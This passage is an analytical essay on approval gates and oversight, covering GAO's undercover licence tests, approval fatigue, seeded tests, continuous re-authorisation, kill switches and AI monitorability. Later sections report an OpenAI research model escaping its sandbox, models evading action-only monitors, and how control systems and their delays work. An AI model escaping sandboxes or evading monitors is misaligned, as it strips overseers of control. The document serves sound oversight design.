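| Gate | Hostile applicants approved | Honest applicants approved | Approval rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 8 of the 10 hostile applicants and refuses nobody else | 2 | 9,990 | 99.92% | 0.2 |
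| Approves everyone | 10 | 9,990 | 100% | 1 |
| Refuses half of all applicants at random | 5 | 4,995 | 50% | 1 |

Of the three gates, only the one that approves almost everybody is useful. The other two are rubber stamps, including the one that looks strictest because it refuses half its applicants. To tell a useful gate from a rubber stamp, an operator has to know how the gate treats unsafe applicants. The operator may never have knowingly encountered one, but it can send some through the gate as a test.

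### Three undercover tests of radioactive licences

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has done this several times with licences for radioactive material. Hospitals use the material to treat cancer and industry uses it to find flaws in welds, but terrorists could scatter it with explosives in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues some of the licences, and most states issue their own under agreements with it. An international scale sorts amounts of the material into five categories, of which Category 1 is the most dangerous. GAO's tests mostly concerned Category 3, which can permanently injure someone who handles it without protection.

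For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators invented two companies and sent nearly identical applications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and to a state. Nine days later, an NRC examiner phoned to ask for corrections, including a written promise that the company would bring its machines back to its office between jobs. The company had no office or machines, but the investigators faxed the promise. They received a genuine licence from the NRC about four weeks after applying.

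The NRC had given its examiners 12 screening criteria, including one that suggested a web search for the company. An examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could mark all 12 "no" or "not applicable" without checking anything. GAO concluded that a web search or a few phone calls would have raised serious doubts.

The state's examiner said she would visit the company before granting a licence, as the state always did, and the investigators withdrew. PBS News Hour (2007) identified the state as Maryland and reported that officials there had described a seven-month process.

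The NRC's licence covered only small amounts. GAO's investigators removed the limit from their copy, and two suppliers agreed to sell them more than the NRC had approved. One supplier's representative said the company compared each order with the customer's faxed licence but didn't ask the NRC whether it was accurate. After GAO reported its results, the NRC suspended this type of licensing while it worked out what to change, then issued new guidance on when to visit an applicant.

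By the time of the next test, the NRC was directing its own offices and the states to visit every unknown applicant. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how investigators rented empty premises for three invented companies and did nothing to make the sites look like businesses. In two cases, officials visited, asked questions and didn't grant the licence. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and granted it. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the investigators had promised to build the facilities, hire staff and arrange secure storage once they had the licence. GAO then got sellers to agree to supply amounts that together made up a Category 2 quantity.

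Duncan White, a senior health physicist at the NRC, wrote that the state officials who granted the licence hadn't completed all the required steps, while those who refused the other two had. The NRC and the states retrained all their licensing and inspection staff.

In the third test, the investigators bypassed the regulators. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that they sent forged licences to two American sellers, and each shipped a Category 3 quantity. The investigators refused delivery, so the material never left the control of the shipper or the seller. The site visits and retraining made no difference because no regulator dealt with the buyers.

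A foreign seller stopped one purchase by contacting the state to confirm the buyer's licence. The state recognised the licence as a forgery and alerted the FBI. No US rule required the seller to ask, and it lost the sale by asking.

### A costly review that ended in a piece of paper

An examiner may spend weeks on a licence application, and an inspector may visit the premises. But if the seller then looks only at a copy of the licence, the seller is relying on a static token, and a weak one, because a forger can change what it permits. The seller can benefit from the review only by asking the regulator what it approved.

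Sellers of Category 1 and 2 radioactive material must check the buyer's license with the regulator. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* puts the number of these transfers at about 11,000 a year. Sellers of Category 3 material may rely on the paper license. A weaker check for a smaller quantity would be reasonable if each buyer could get only one such quantity, but GAO's investigators showed twice that a buyer could combine several. To catch this, the regulator would need to add up each buyer's orders, and it doesn't centrally track Category 3 material.

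In the second test, the licensing process stopped two of the three invented companies, so these tests don't show that the process as a whole approved applicants without checking them. But a hostile buyer will choose the easiest route, and someone with a convincing forgery had no reason to face an inspector.

The NRC reviewed alternatives to the paper licence in 2008 but kept it, deciding that replacing some 20,000 licences would be impractical and too expensive. When GAO asked for immediate checks in 2022, the agency replied that sudden new requirements could disrupt medical, academic and industrial work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger*. The NRC also considers Category 3 material unlikely to kill anyone.

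Much of the disagreement is about which harms to count. In setting security rules, the NRC considers prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation. GAO also includes deaths during an evacuation, cleanup costs and the loss of contaminated buildings, and estimates that a Category 3 dirty bomb could cause billions of dollars of damage. An accident at the University of Washington in May 2019 cost $156 million, and it involved less than a Category 3 quantity. GAO has the better argument, because a regulator that leaves out most of the harm will find almost any check too expensive, and sellers already confirm thousands of licences a year for the larger quantities.

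The rule on verifying licences has largely stayed the same. The NRC's staff drafted a stricter one that would have required sellers to confirm Category 3 licences with the regulator or through its online system. The commissioners tied 2–2 on the draft in March 2024, and a Federal Register notice (2024) ended work on it the following month. They had also tied 2–2 in 2009 over whether to track Category 3 material. The text in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *Transfer of byproduct material*) still allows a seller to rely on a copy of the licence or on the buyer's own written statement that it has one.

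In May, the NRC (2026) proposed keeping the copy method and extending it to a new type of licence, which users would get by registering, paying a fee and certifying that they understand the conditions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final version. The NRC plans to test features that would make licences harder to forge, such as QR codes, but GAO reports that the NRC has postponed the tests and now expects to finish them in early 2027. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) asked Congress to consider imposing the stricter checks by law. A bill to do so had not left its first committee by February 2026.

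GAO could get changes only to the part of the process that the NRC's examiners controlled. In 2019, the NRC updated its guidance to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant, including questions about security, and GAO now counts its recommendation for that change as met.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one harmless request after another gradually stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file, so they could have many requests to approve.

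Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking. A test that included dangerous commands provides better evidence. People blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax, which described Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 prompts.

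People in the test therefore approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. If they approve 97% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is about 0.89. After 50 prompts it rises to about 0.98, so a user late in a long session very nearly meets the definition of a rubber stamp. The comparison is rough because the 97% comes from everyday use and covers all commands, not just safe ones.

Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions went on. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was explaining why it had made the classifier the default for many users. Even so, the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large for presentation to explain.

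Similar patterns appear when people review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers became 9.1 percentage points more likely over time to approve code from GitHub's Copilot agent. Among people who reviewed the work of several agents, approval rose by a similar amount for each agent, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests that the reviewers had changed, though the agents may all have been improving at once. The paper describes the comparison as underpowered, meaning it had too little data to settle the question.

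Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust. But experience doesn't only make people careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some had probably decided that watching the work was a better use of their attention than answering prompts.

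Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt omits information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had given the user too little information, for instance by showing a routine-looking command that ran a script without showing what the script would do.

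### Interest, haste and foregone conclusions

A reviewer may also have a financial reason to say yes. The sellers who looked at GAO's altered licences earned money only if they accepted them, and in 2007 one seller offered twice as many machines as the investigators had asked for. This doesn't prove that the seller ignored a warning sign, and the foreign seller who phoned the regulator checked despite having the same incentive. But a gate is badly designed if it works only when people act against their own interest. AI developers have a similar problem because they assess applicants who will become paying customers if approved.

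Pressure for speed has a similar effect. In 2007, the NRC took four weeks to approve a company that didn't exist, while the state that insisted on a visit said its process took months. An honest applicant would prefer the NRC's faster process. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, some practitioners said they skipped review when they were short of time.

The NRC is under orders to license nuclear reactors faster while it loses staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most senior and experienced people were leaving. Senators raised the possibility of skipped steps. The agency replied to similar concerns that it would still review each application independently, and nobody has shown that it has cut corners on reactors. But by White's account, a few skipped steps were enough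 to license an empty building in the 2016 test, which is a reason to keep watching for them in reactor reviews.

The most serious cause is that everyone has already reached a conclusion before the check begins. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

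*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, found that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. But those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and the work became a matter of filling in documents. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but presented the task as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without properly checking how BAE Systems had judged the risks.

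Nobody in this case needed to lie. If no finding could have grounded the aircraft, a thorough analysis would have led to the same approval as a careless one. A launch date that everyone expects to keep could affect an AI developer's safety case in the same way that the Nimrod's long flight record affected this one.

### When a weak gate is worse than a token

A gate that stops hardly anybody wastes money unless the harm it guards against is very large, as the earlier calculation showed. It can also do damage if other people rely on it and drop their own precautions.

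Suppose buyers don't need a licence, and sellers catch half of the hostile ones by questioning them. The government then introduces a licence, and sellers trust it and stop asking questions. If the licence review stops only 10% of hostile applicants, the share of hostile buyers who succeed rises from 50% to 90%.

More generally, let g be the share of hostile applicants that the gate stops. Let s be the share that other precautions would stop without the gate, and s′ the share they stop once people rely on it. If the gate and the other precautions catch people independently, the gate lets more hostile applicants through than a token would when

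(1 − g)(1 − s′) > 1 − s

If the other precautions disappear completely, s′ is zero, and the gate must stop the same share as they did just to break even. In the example, a gate that stopped 80% would still be a large improvement. One that stopped 10% would do harm even if it were free, because it would increase wrongful unlocks.

A plain token carries less of this danger than an official approval, since few people take an API key as proof that its holder can be trusted. Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017) describes investigators who posed as law enforcement officers and got approval to collect controlled military equipment. Staff at two of the three warehouses didn't ask for valid identification or check it, presumably because the approved paperwork seemed sufficient.

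Operators of access programmes for AI models deliberately drop a precaution. Anthropic, for instance, relaxes its filters for approved security teams. If the review behind Red Team Access began approving applicants without checking them, a criminal would gain much more by applying than by buying an ordinary API key.

### Seeded applications and the rule of three

The most direct way to find a gate that approves without checking is to do what GAO did and submit invented applications that a working gate should refuse. The operator, or someone it hires, mixes these *seeded applications* in with real ones. Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise them, because they could then check more carefully than usual, just as an AI model that recognises a safety test could behave better than usual.

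A test of an access gate should follow each fake application through to the final decision. GAO sent 10 fictitious applications to government health insurance marketplaces. Eight failed the online identity check, so a test of that step alone would have recorded a success rate of 80%. The marketplaces then approved all 10, including some with Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. In a later round, described in GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, they initially approved all 15. The identity check had almost no influence on who got in, though a marketplace may have good reason to be lenient, because a mistaken refusal can leave a sick person without insurance.

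Ten approvals out of 10 are strong evidence that the marketplaces approved most such applications. If they had approved fewer than about 74%, the chance of all 10 succeeding would have been under 5%. Showing that a gate works takes many more trials.

Suppose a gate wrongly approves a share p of seeded applications. The chance that it refuses all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. For large n, the answer is approximately

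p = 3 / n

By the statistical *rule of three*, an operator who sees 300 refusals in a row can be about 95% confident that the gate fails no more than 1% of the time. The operator can't conclude that the gate never fails, just as passing a series of tests can't prove that an AI model never misbehaves.

| Seeded applications, all refused | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 15 | About 20% |
| 30 | About 10% |
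| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Fifteen refusals would be just about enough to support the 20% assumed in the earlier worked example. If each review takes two weeks of somebody's attention, an operator could manage 15 but probably not 300. In GAO's second test, one of three applications succeeded, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%. That one success still proved that the gate had a flaw, which was enough to justify a repair.

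The trials also have to be independent. If 300 applications use the same forged passport, they test only one forgery. The result applies only to the kinds of deception the testers tried. After GAO's second test, the regulators trained their staff to look harder at applicants' premises, but the next investigators didn't rent any premises.

An operator should compare the result with how the gate treats honest applicants, since a gate that refused everybody would pass every seeded test. It must also make sure that a test application does no damage if it is approved. GAO's investigators abandoned their attempt to test imports partly because they couldn't guarantee control of the material on its way to the United States. An AI developer has an easier task, because it can mark a test account so that approval unlocks nothing.

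### Reasons, reviewers and follow-up

Seeded applications show that reviewers are missing things, and a written record can help explain why. In 2007, the NRC's form made approval the easy choice because examiners had to record what they had consulted only if they took a further step. A better form would have reviewers record what they checked, what they found, and what would have led them to refuse. A second reviewer could then decide a sample of the files again without knowing the first decision. If two careful reviewers often disagree, or can't tell from the file why an application was approved, the written reasons probably only make the review look rigorous.

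A longer safety case isn't always better, as the Nimrod's shows. Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion. He also wanted them to be short enough for people to use.

When approvals are repetitive, asking fewer, clearer questions helps. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they could undo an action, so they can tell a reversible deletion from a permanent one. Hyrax notes that Claude Code users approve nearly every individual command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but people do seem to read the plans. An automated filter could handle the routine commands so that people aren't already tired when they review the unusual ones.

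Reviewers should lose nothing by refusing an application. An AI developer can keep the decision away from its sales staff and avoid judging reviewers by how many applications they approve. It can also assign applications at random, so that applicants can't pick a friendly reviewer. If the person making the final check profits from the transaction, as sellers of radioactive material do, the operator can require them to confirm the approval with whoever issued it. The foreign seller made one enquiry and uncovered a forgery that had fooled two other companies.

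The operator can also recheck a random sample of approved applicants to find out whether they were who they claimed to be and did what they had promised. This catches errors that seeded tests miss, because real hostile applicants may use tricks the testers didn't think of. The error rate it finds is only a minimum, since some misuse will stay hidden.

Follow-up checks are useful only if somebody acts on the results. The US Commerce Department used to check on foreign buyers of dual-use goods after they had shipped. GAO's *Export Controls* found in 2004 that a company with an unfavourable result might face more scrutiny the next time it applied, but could still get a licence.

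## When access must be checked again

A follow-up check can catch an applicant who fooled the reviewers, or one who deserved approval at first but no longer does. Suppose an operator approves an honest testing firm in January. In March, a thief steals one tester's login. In May, another tester leaves for a competitor and nobody closes the account. By autumn, the firm has stopped testing and sells surveillance tools. The January file was accurate when the operator approved it, but it no longer describes the people using the model.

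Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant in September, limits the approval to the uses in the application and warns that Anthropic may narrow or revoke it if the activity falls outside them. But the October rules let an administrator add colleagues without reapplying, so the users can change. The capability can change too, since the three tiers started with Mythos 5.1 and now also cover Mythos 5.2. If a newer model is better at hacking, wrongly unlocking it could do more harm than the reviewers considered.

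### When an agent's parts change

An AI agent can change overnight if its supplier updates the model or one of the tools. Any earlier test results are then from a previous version of the agent.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes basing an agent's permissions on evidence that is still valid and still applies to that agent. The agent never gets more authority than the party it acts for, and each authorisation covers particular versions. For example, a company might let an agent change live databases after testing it with one model. If the supplier replaced the model, the agent would lose that permission until somebody tested the new version, though it might still be allowed to read the data. The paper acknowledges that existing standards and products provide most of the parts, including revocation and identities for programs. Its contribution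 is to connect these parts to the evidence.

Tools need similar treatment. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, in which a tool's provider signs each version of the tool's definition, including the permissions it needs. An operator could use this to notice when an approved tool requires more permissions than before. They also describe VERA, which covers agents shared by several people. If one person leaves, the operator can remove that person's link to the agent, and the others can keep using it as long as they have their own authorisation.

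### By date, by signal or by action

| Method | What starts the check | Suits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | A date in the calendar | Slow changes, such as a new line of business | Harm done between reviews |
| Re-check on a signal | News of an event, such as a dismissal or a stolen login | Sudden changes that somebody notices | Changes nobody notices or reports |
| Check before each dangerous action | The request itself | Actions that do severe harm at once | Harm spread over many requests that look harmless |

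An operator can partly close the last gap by keeping a record of earlier requests. Zhou and Zhang cite Bounded Agents, a system that tracks an agent's history, scope and budget within a session and refuses prohibited combinations of actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to do one after the other.

Re-checking access in response to signals and re-checking it before actions are both central to *zero trust*, an approach to security that NIST set out in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207) in 2020. Older company networks checked people at the edge and largely trusted them once inside. Under zero trust, users are not trusted just because they are on the company's network. A component called the policy engine decides whether to grant access to each resource for each session, using current information about the user,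 the device and the request. An enforcement point between the user and the resource then opens or closes the connection. If a tester's laptop loses its malware protection at noon, the policy engine can withdraw access it granted at nine.

This is harder when the information belongs to another company. API Evangelist, a site about APIs, gives the example of a user whose employer fires them 40 minutes into the life of a one-hour token. The standard login protocols provide no way to notify the service, so the token keeps working for the remaining 20 minutes.

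*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a common set of messages that a transmitter, such as the employer's login system, sends to a receiver, such as an AI service. The receiver can then reduce or end access for the affected person, program, device or session. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes three events in detail: a revoked session, a changed credential, and a device that starts or stops meeting the company's security rules.

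CAEP works only between organisations that have agreed to cooperate, and only for events that one of them notices. KnowBe4 couldn't have warned anyone about its North Korean engineer before it found out about him. None of the three events would reveal that a testing firm had moved into surveillance. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, CAEP governs how long a token stays valid, but not which actions it authorises. An operator that receives these signals still needs narrow permissions and an occasional review.

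### How often to review

The best interval between reviews balances their cost against the harm that builds up while nobody is looking. Suppose a review costs c, an account goes bad at a rate of λ a year, and a bad account does harm h for each year it stays open. The operator reviews every T years, so it spends c/T a year on each account. An account that goes bad is equally likely to do so at any point between reviews, so it stays open for T/2 on average before the next one. The expected yearly cost is therefore about

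c/T + λhT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + λh/2 = 0

T = √(2c / λh)

With a $50 review, a 1% yearly chance of going bad and harm of $1 million a year, T is 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

| Interval | Reviews, per year | Expected harm, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $2,600 | $100 | $2,700 |
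| Five weeks | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Six months | $100 | $2,500 | $2,600 |
| One year | $50 | $5,000 | $5,050 |

Rough estimates are often good enough because of the square root. If the harm is four times the estimate, the best interval only halves. An account that could do just $10,000 of harm a year needs a review once a year.

Signals make reviews less urgent. If signals catch 80% of bad accounts immediately, reviews only have to find the other 20%, and the best interval between reviews rises to about 12 weeks.

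The formula assumes that a review catches every bad account. If each review independently catches only 20% of them, a bad account stays open for 4.5 intervals on average instead of half of one. The best interval falls to about 12 days, and the total cost triples to $3,000 a year. Even these figures are optimistic, since a reviewer who misses an account because its paperwork looks fine will probably miss it again 12 days later, and people who review the same accounts that often may start approving them by habit. An operator whose reviews miss most bad accounts should improve the reviews before making them more frequent.

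### When one use does all the harm

The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily. This is reasonable for someone who slowly copies a model through its answers, but it does not hold for a thief who needs only one exploit.

Suppose the thief gets the exploit within an hour of stealing a login, and the exploit does $1 million of harm. If the operator reviews the account every five weeks, the chance that a review falls within that hour is less than 1 in 800. An even chance would require a review every two hours, which would cost about $219,000 a year and prevent about $5,000 of expected harm.

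A check before the exploit takes far less effort. The operator could ask for a fresh touch of a hardware key, which would stop a thief who had taken over a session from somewhere else. A dishonest tester could still touch the key, so the operator could ask the tester for the client's permission to test this particular system and confirm it with the client. This would establish whose server the exploit is for, which approving the firm does not. Confirming permission takes someone's time, so it suits the few requests that could do severe harm at once. For the rest, the operator has to look at what users did afterwards.

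### Records that reviewers need and users fear

An operator can't review an account's behaviour without a record of it. A security tester's record can be more sensitive than a passport, because it may describe an unfixed flaw in a client's system.

Under its earlier rules, Anthropic would keep data for this purpose for 30 days and then delete it automatically, unless its safety systems had flagged the data or the law required otherwise. It would also log all human access in a form that reviewers couldn't alter.

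A 30-day retention limit protects users, but it also restricts what a reviewer can find. A reviewer who checked an account every five weeks would miss the first few days of unflagged records. A forbidden project that a user had split into small questions over several months would be even harder to piece together. The operator could review monthly instead, or keep a short summary of each account's activity for longer than the full text.

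Many companies consider even 30 days too long. At first, Anthropic didn't allow zero data retention for its most capable models on any platform. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company dropped this restriction in September, after businesses complained that they couldn't easily use the models with sensitive information. OpenAI had already adopted zero retention.

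The cyber programme's exemption for internal work doesn't cover security products that organisations build for customers. The programme normally requires human review of safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support this review, so Anthropic currently admits only exempt organisations there, even though they are the users it can observe least.

An exemption can make sense if Anthropic has other grounds for trusting the customer. A bank that tests only its own systems and monitors its own staff is a better candidate than a new firm that tests strangers' systems. But an exemption removes evidence the operator could use to notice a stolen login or a change of purpose, so the operator should ask for other evidence in return, such as timely signals from the bank's login system. Anthropic's plan to let customers store the records themselves is a possible compromise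 if a dishonest customer can't delete them.

### Thirty-five seconds

Noticing misuse does little good if the operator can't stop it quickly. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access by reaching an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it offline. A monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, leaving staff unsure whether it should have. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

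OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets its own ID when it starts, and that any job that runs a model as an agent needs an approved safety case. Each time a job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the ID is still authorised. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room, which then refuses all later requests from that job.

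OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers keep changing the code for individual jobs. That software stops a job by giving it no more output, so the job doesn't have to respond to a stop instruction. If Control Room breaks down, every research job loses access. That is a sensible default for dangerous models, but doing the same to ordinary customers would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

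The 35-second delay comes from caching. The system stores recent approvals so that it doesn't have to make a new decision for each of a huge number of requests. A stored approval works much like a token that expires in 35 seconds. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The delay before the decision is usually much longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Withdrawal could therefore take an hour even if everyone met the targets. This monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

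Cutting off a model's output within an hour is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes all day. At PocketOS, even 35 seconds would have been too slow, because the agent needed only nine seconds. Cutting off output also doesn't reverse commands the model has already sent.

### Monitors that see less

Withdrawing access quickly depends on a monitor detecting that something is wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the *monitorability* of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that cheats, which is easier to catch if the model writes down its intention in its reasoning.

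AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

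These results concern AI agents more than the people who use them. If a criminal types a request for ransomware, the record still shows the request. But if an approved tester hands a week's work to an agent, the operator has to judge thousands of actions, and the agent's written reasoning may no longer explain why it took them. If the agent attacks the wrong server, the operator may be unable to tell whether the tester intended it, the agent made a mistake, or somebody had hijacked the agent.

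A gate that relies on monitoring can therefore get weaker without any change to its rules. In the earlier example, signals that caught 80% of bad accounts allowed 12 weeks between reviews. If a new model reduced that share to 40%, the best interval would fall to just under seven weeks. The operator might not notice, because a monitor that misses more also raises fewer alerts. The operator can check by planting known misbehaviour for the monitor to catch, much as it would send seeded applications through a gate, and repeating the test with each new model.

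If the monitor does worse, the operator can ask applicants for more evidence at the start or unlock less. The operator can also limit what a model can reach, which reduces the harm from behaviour that no monitor notices. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.
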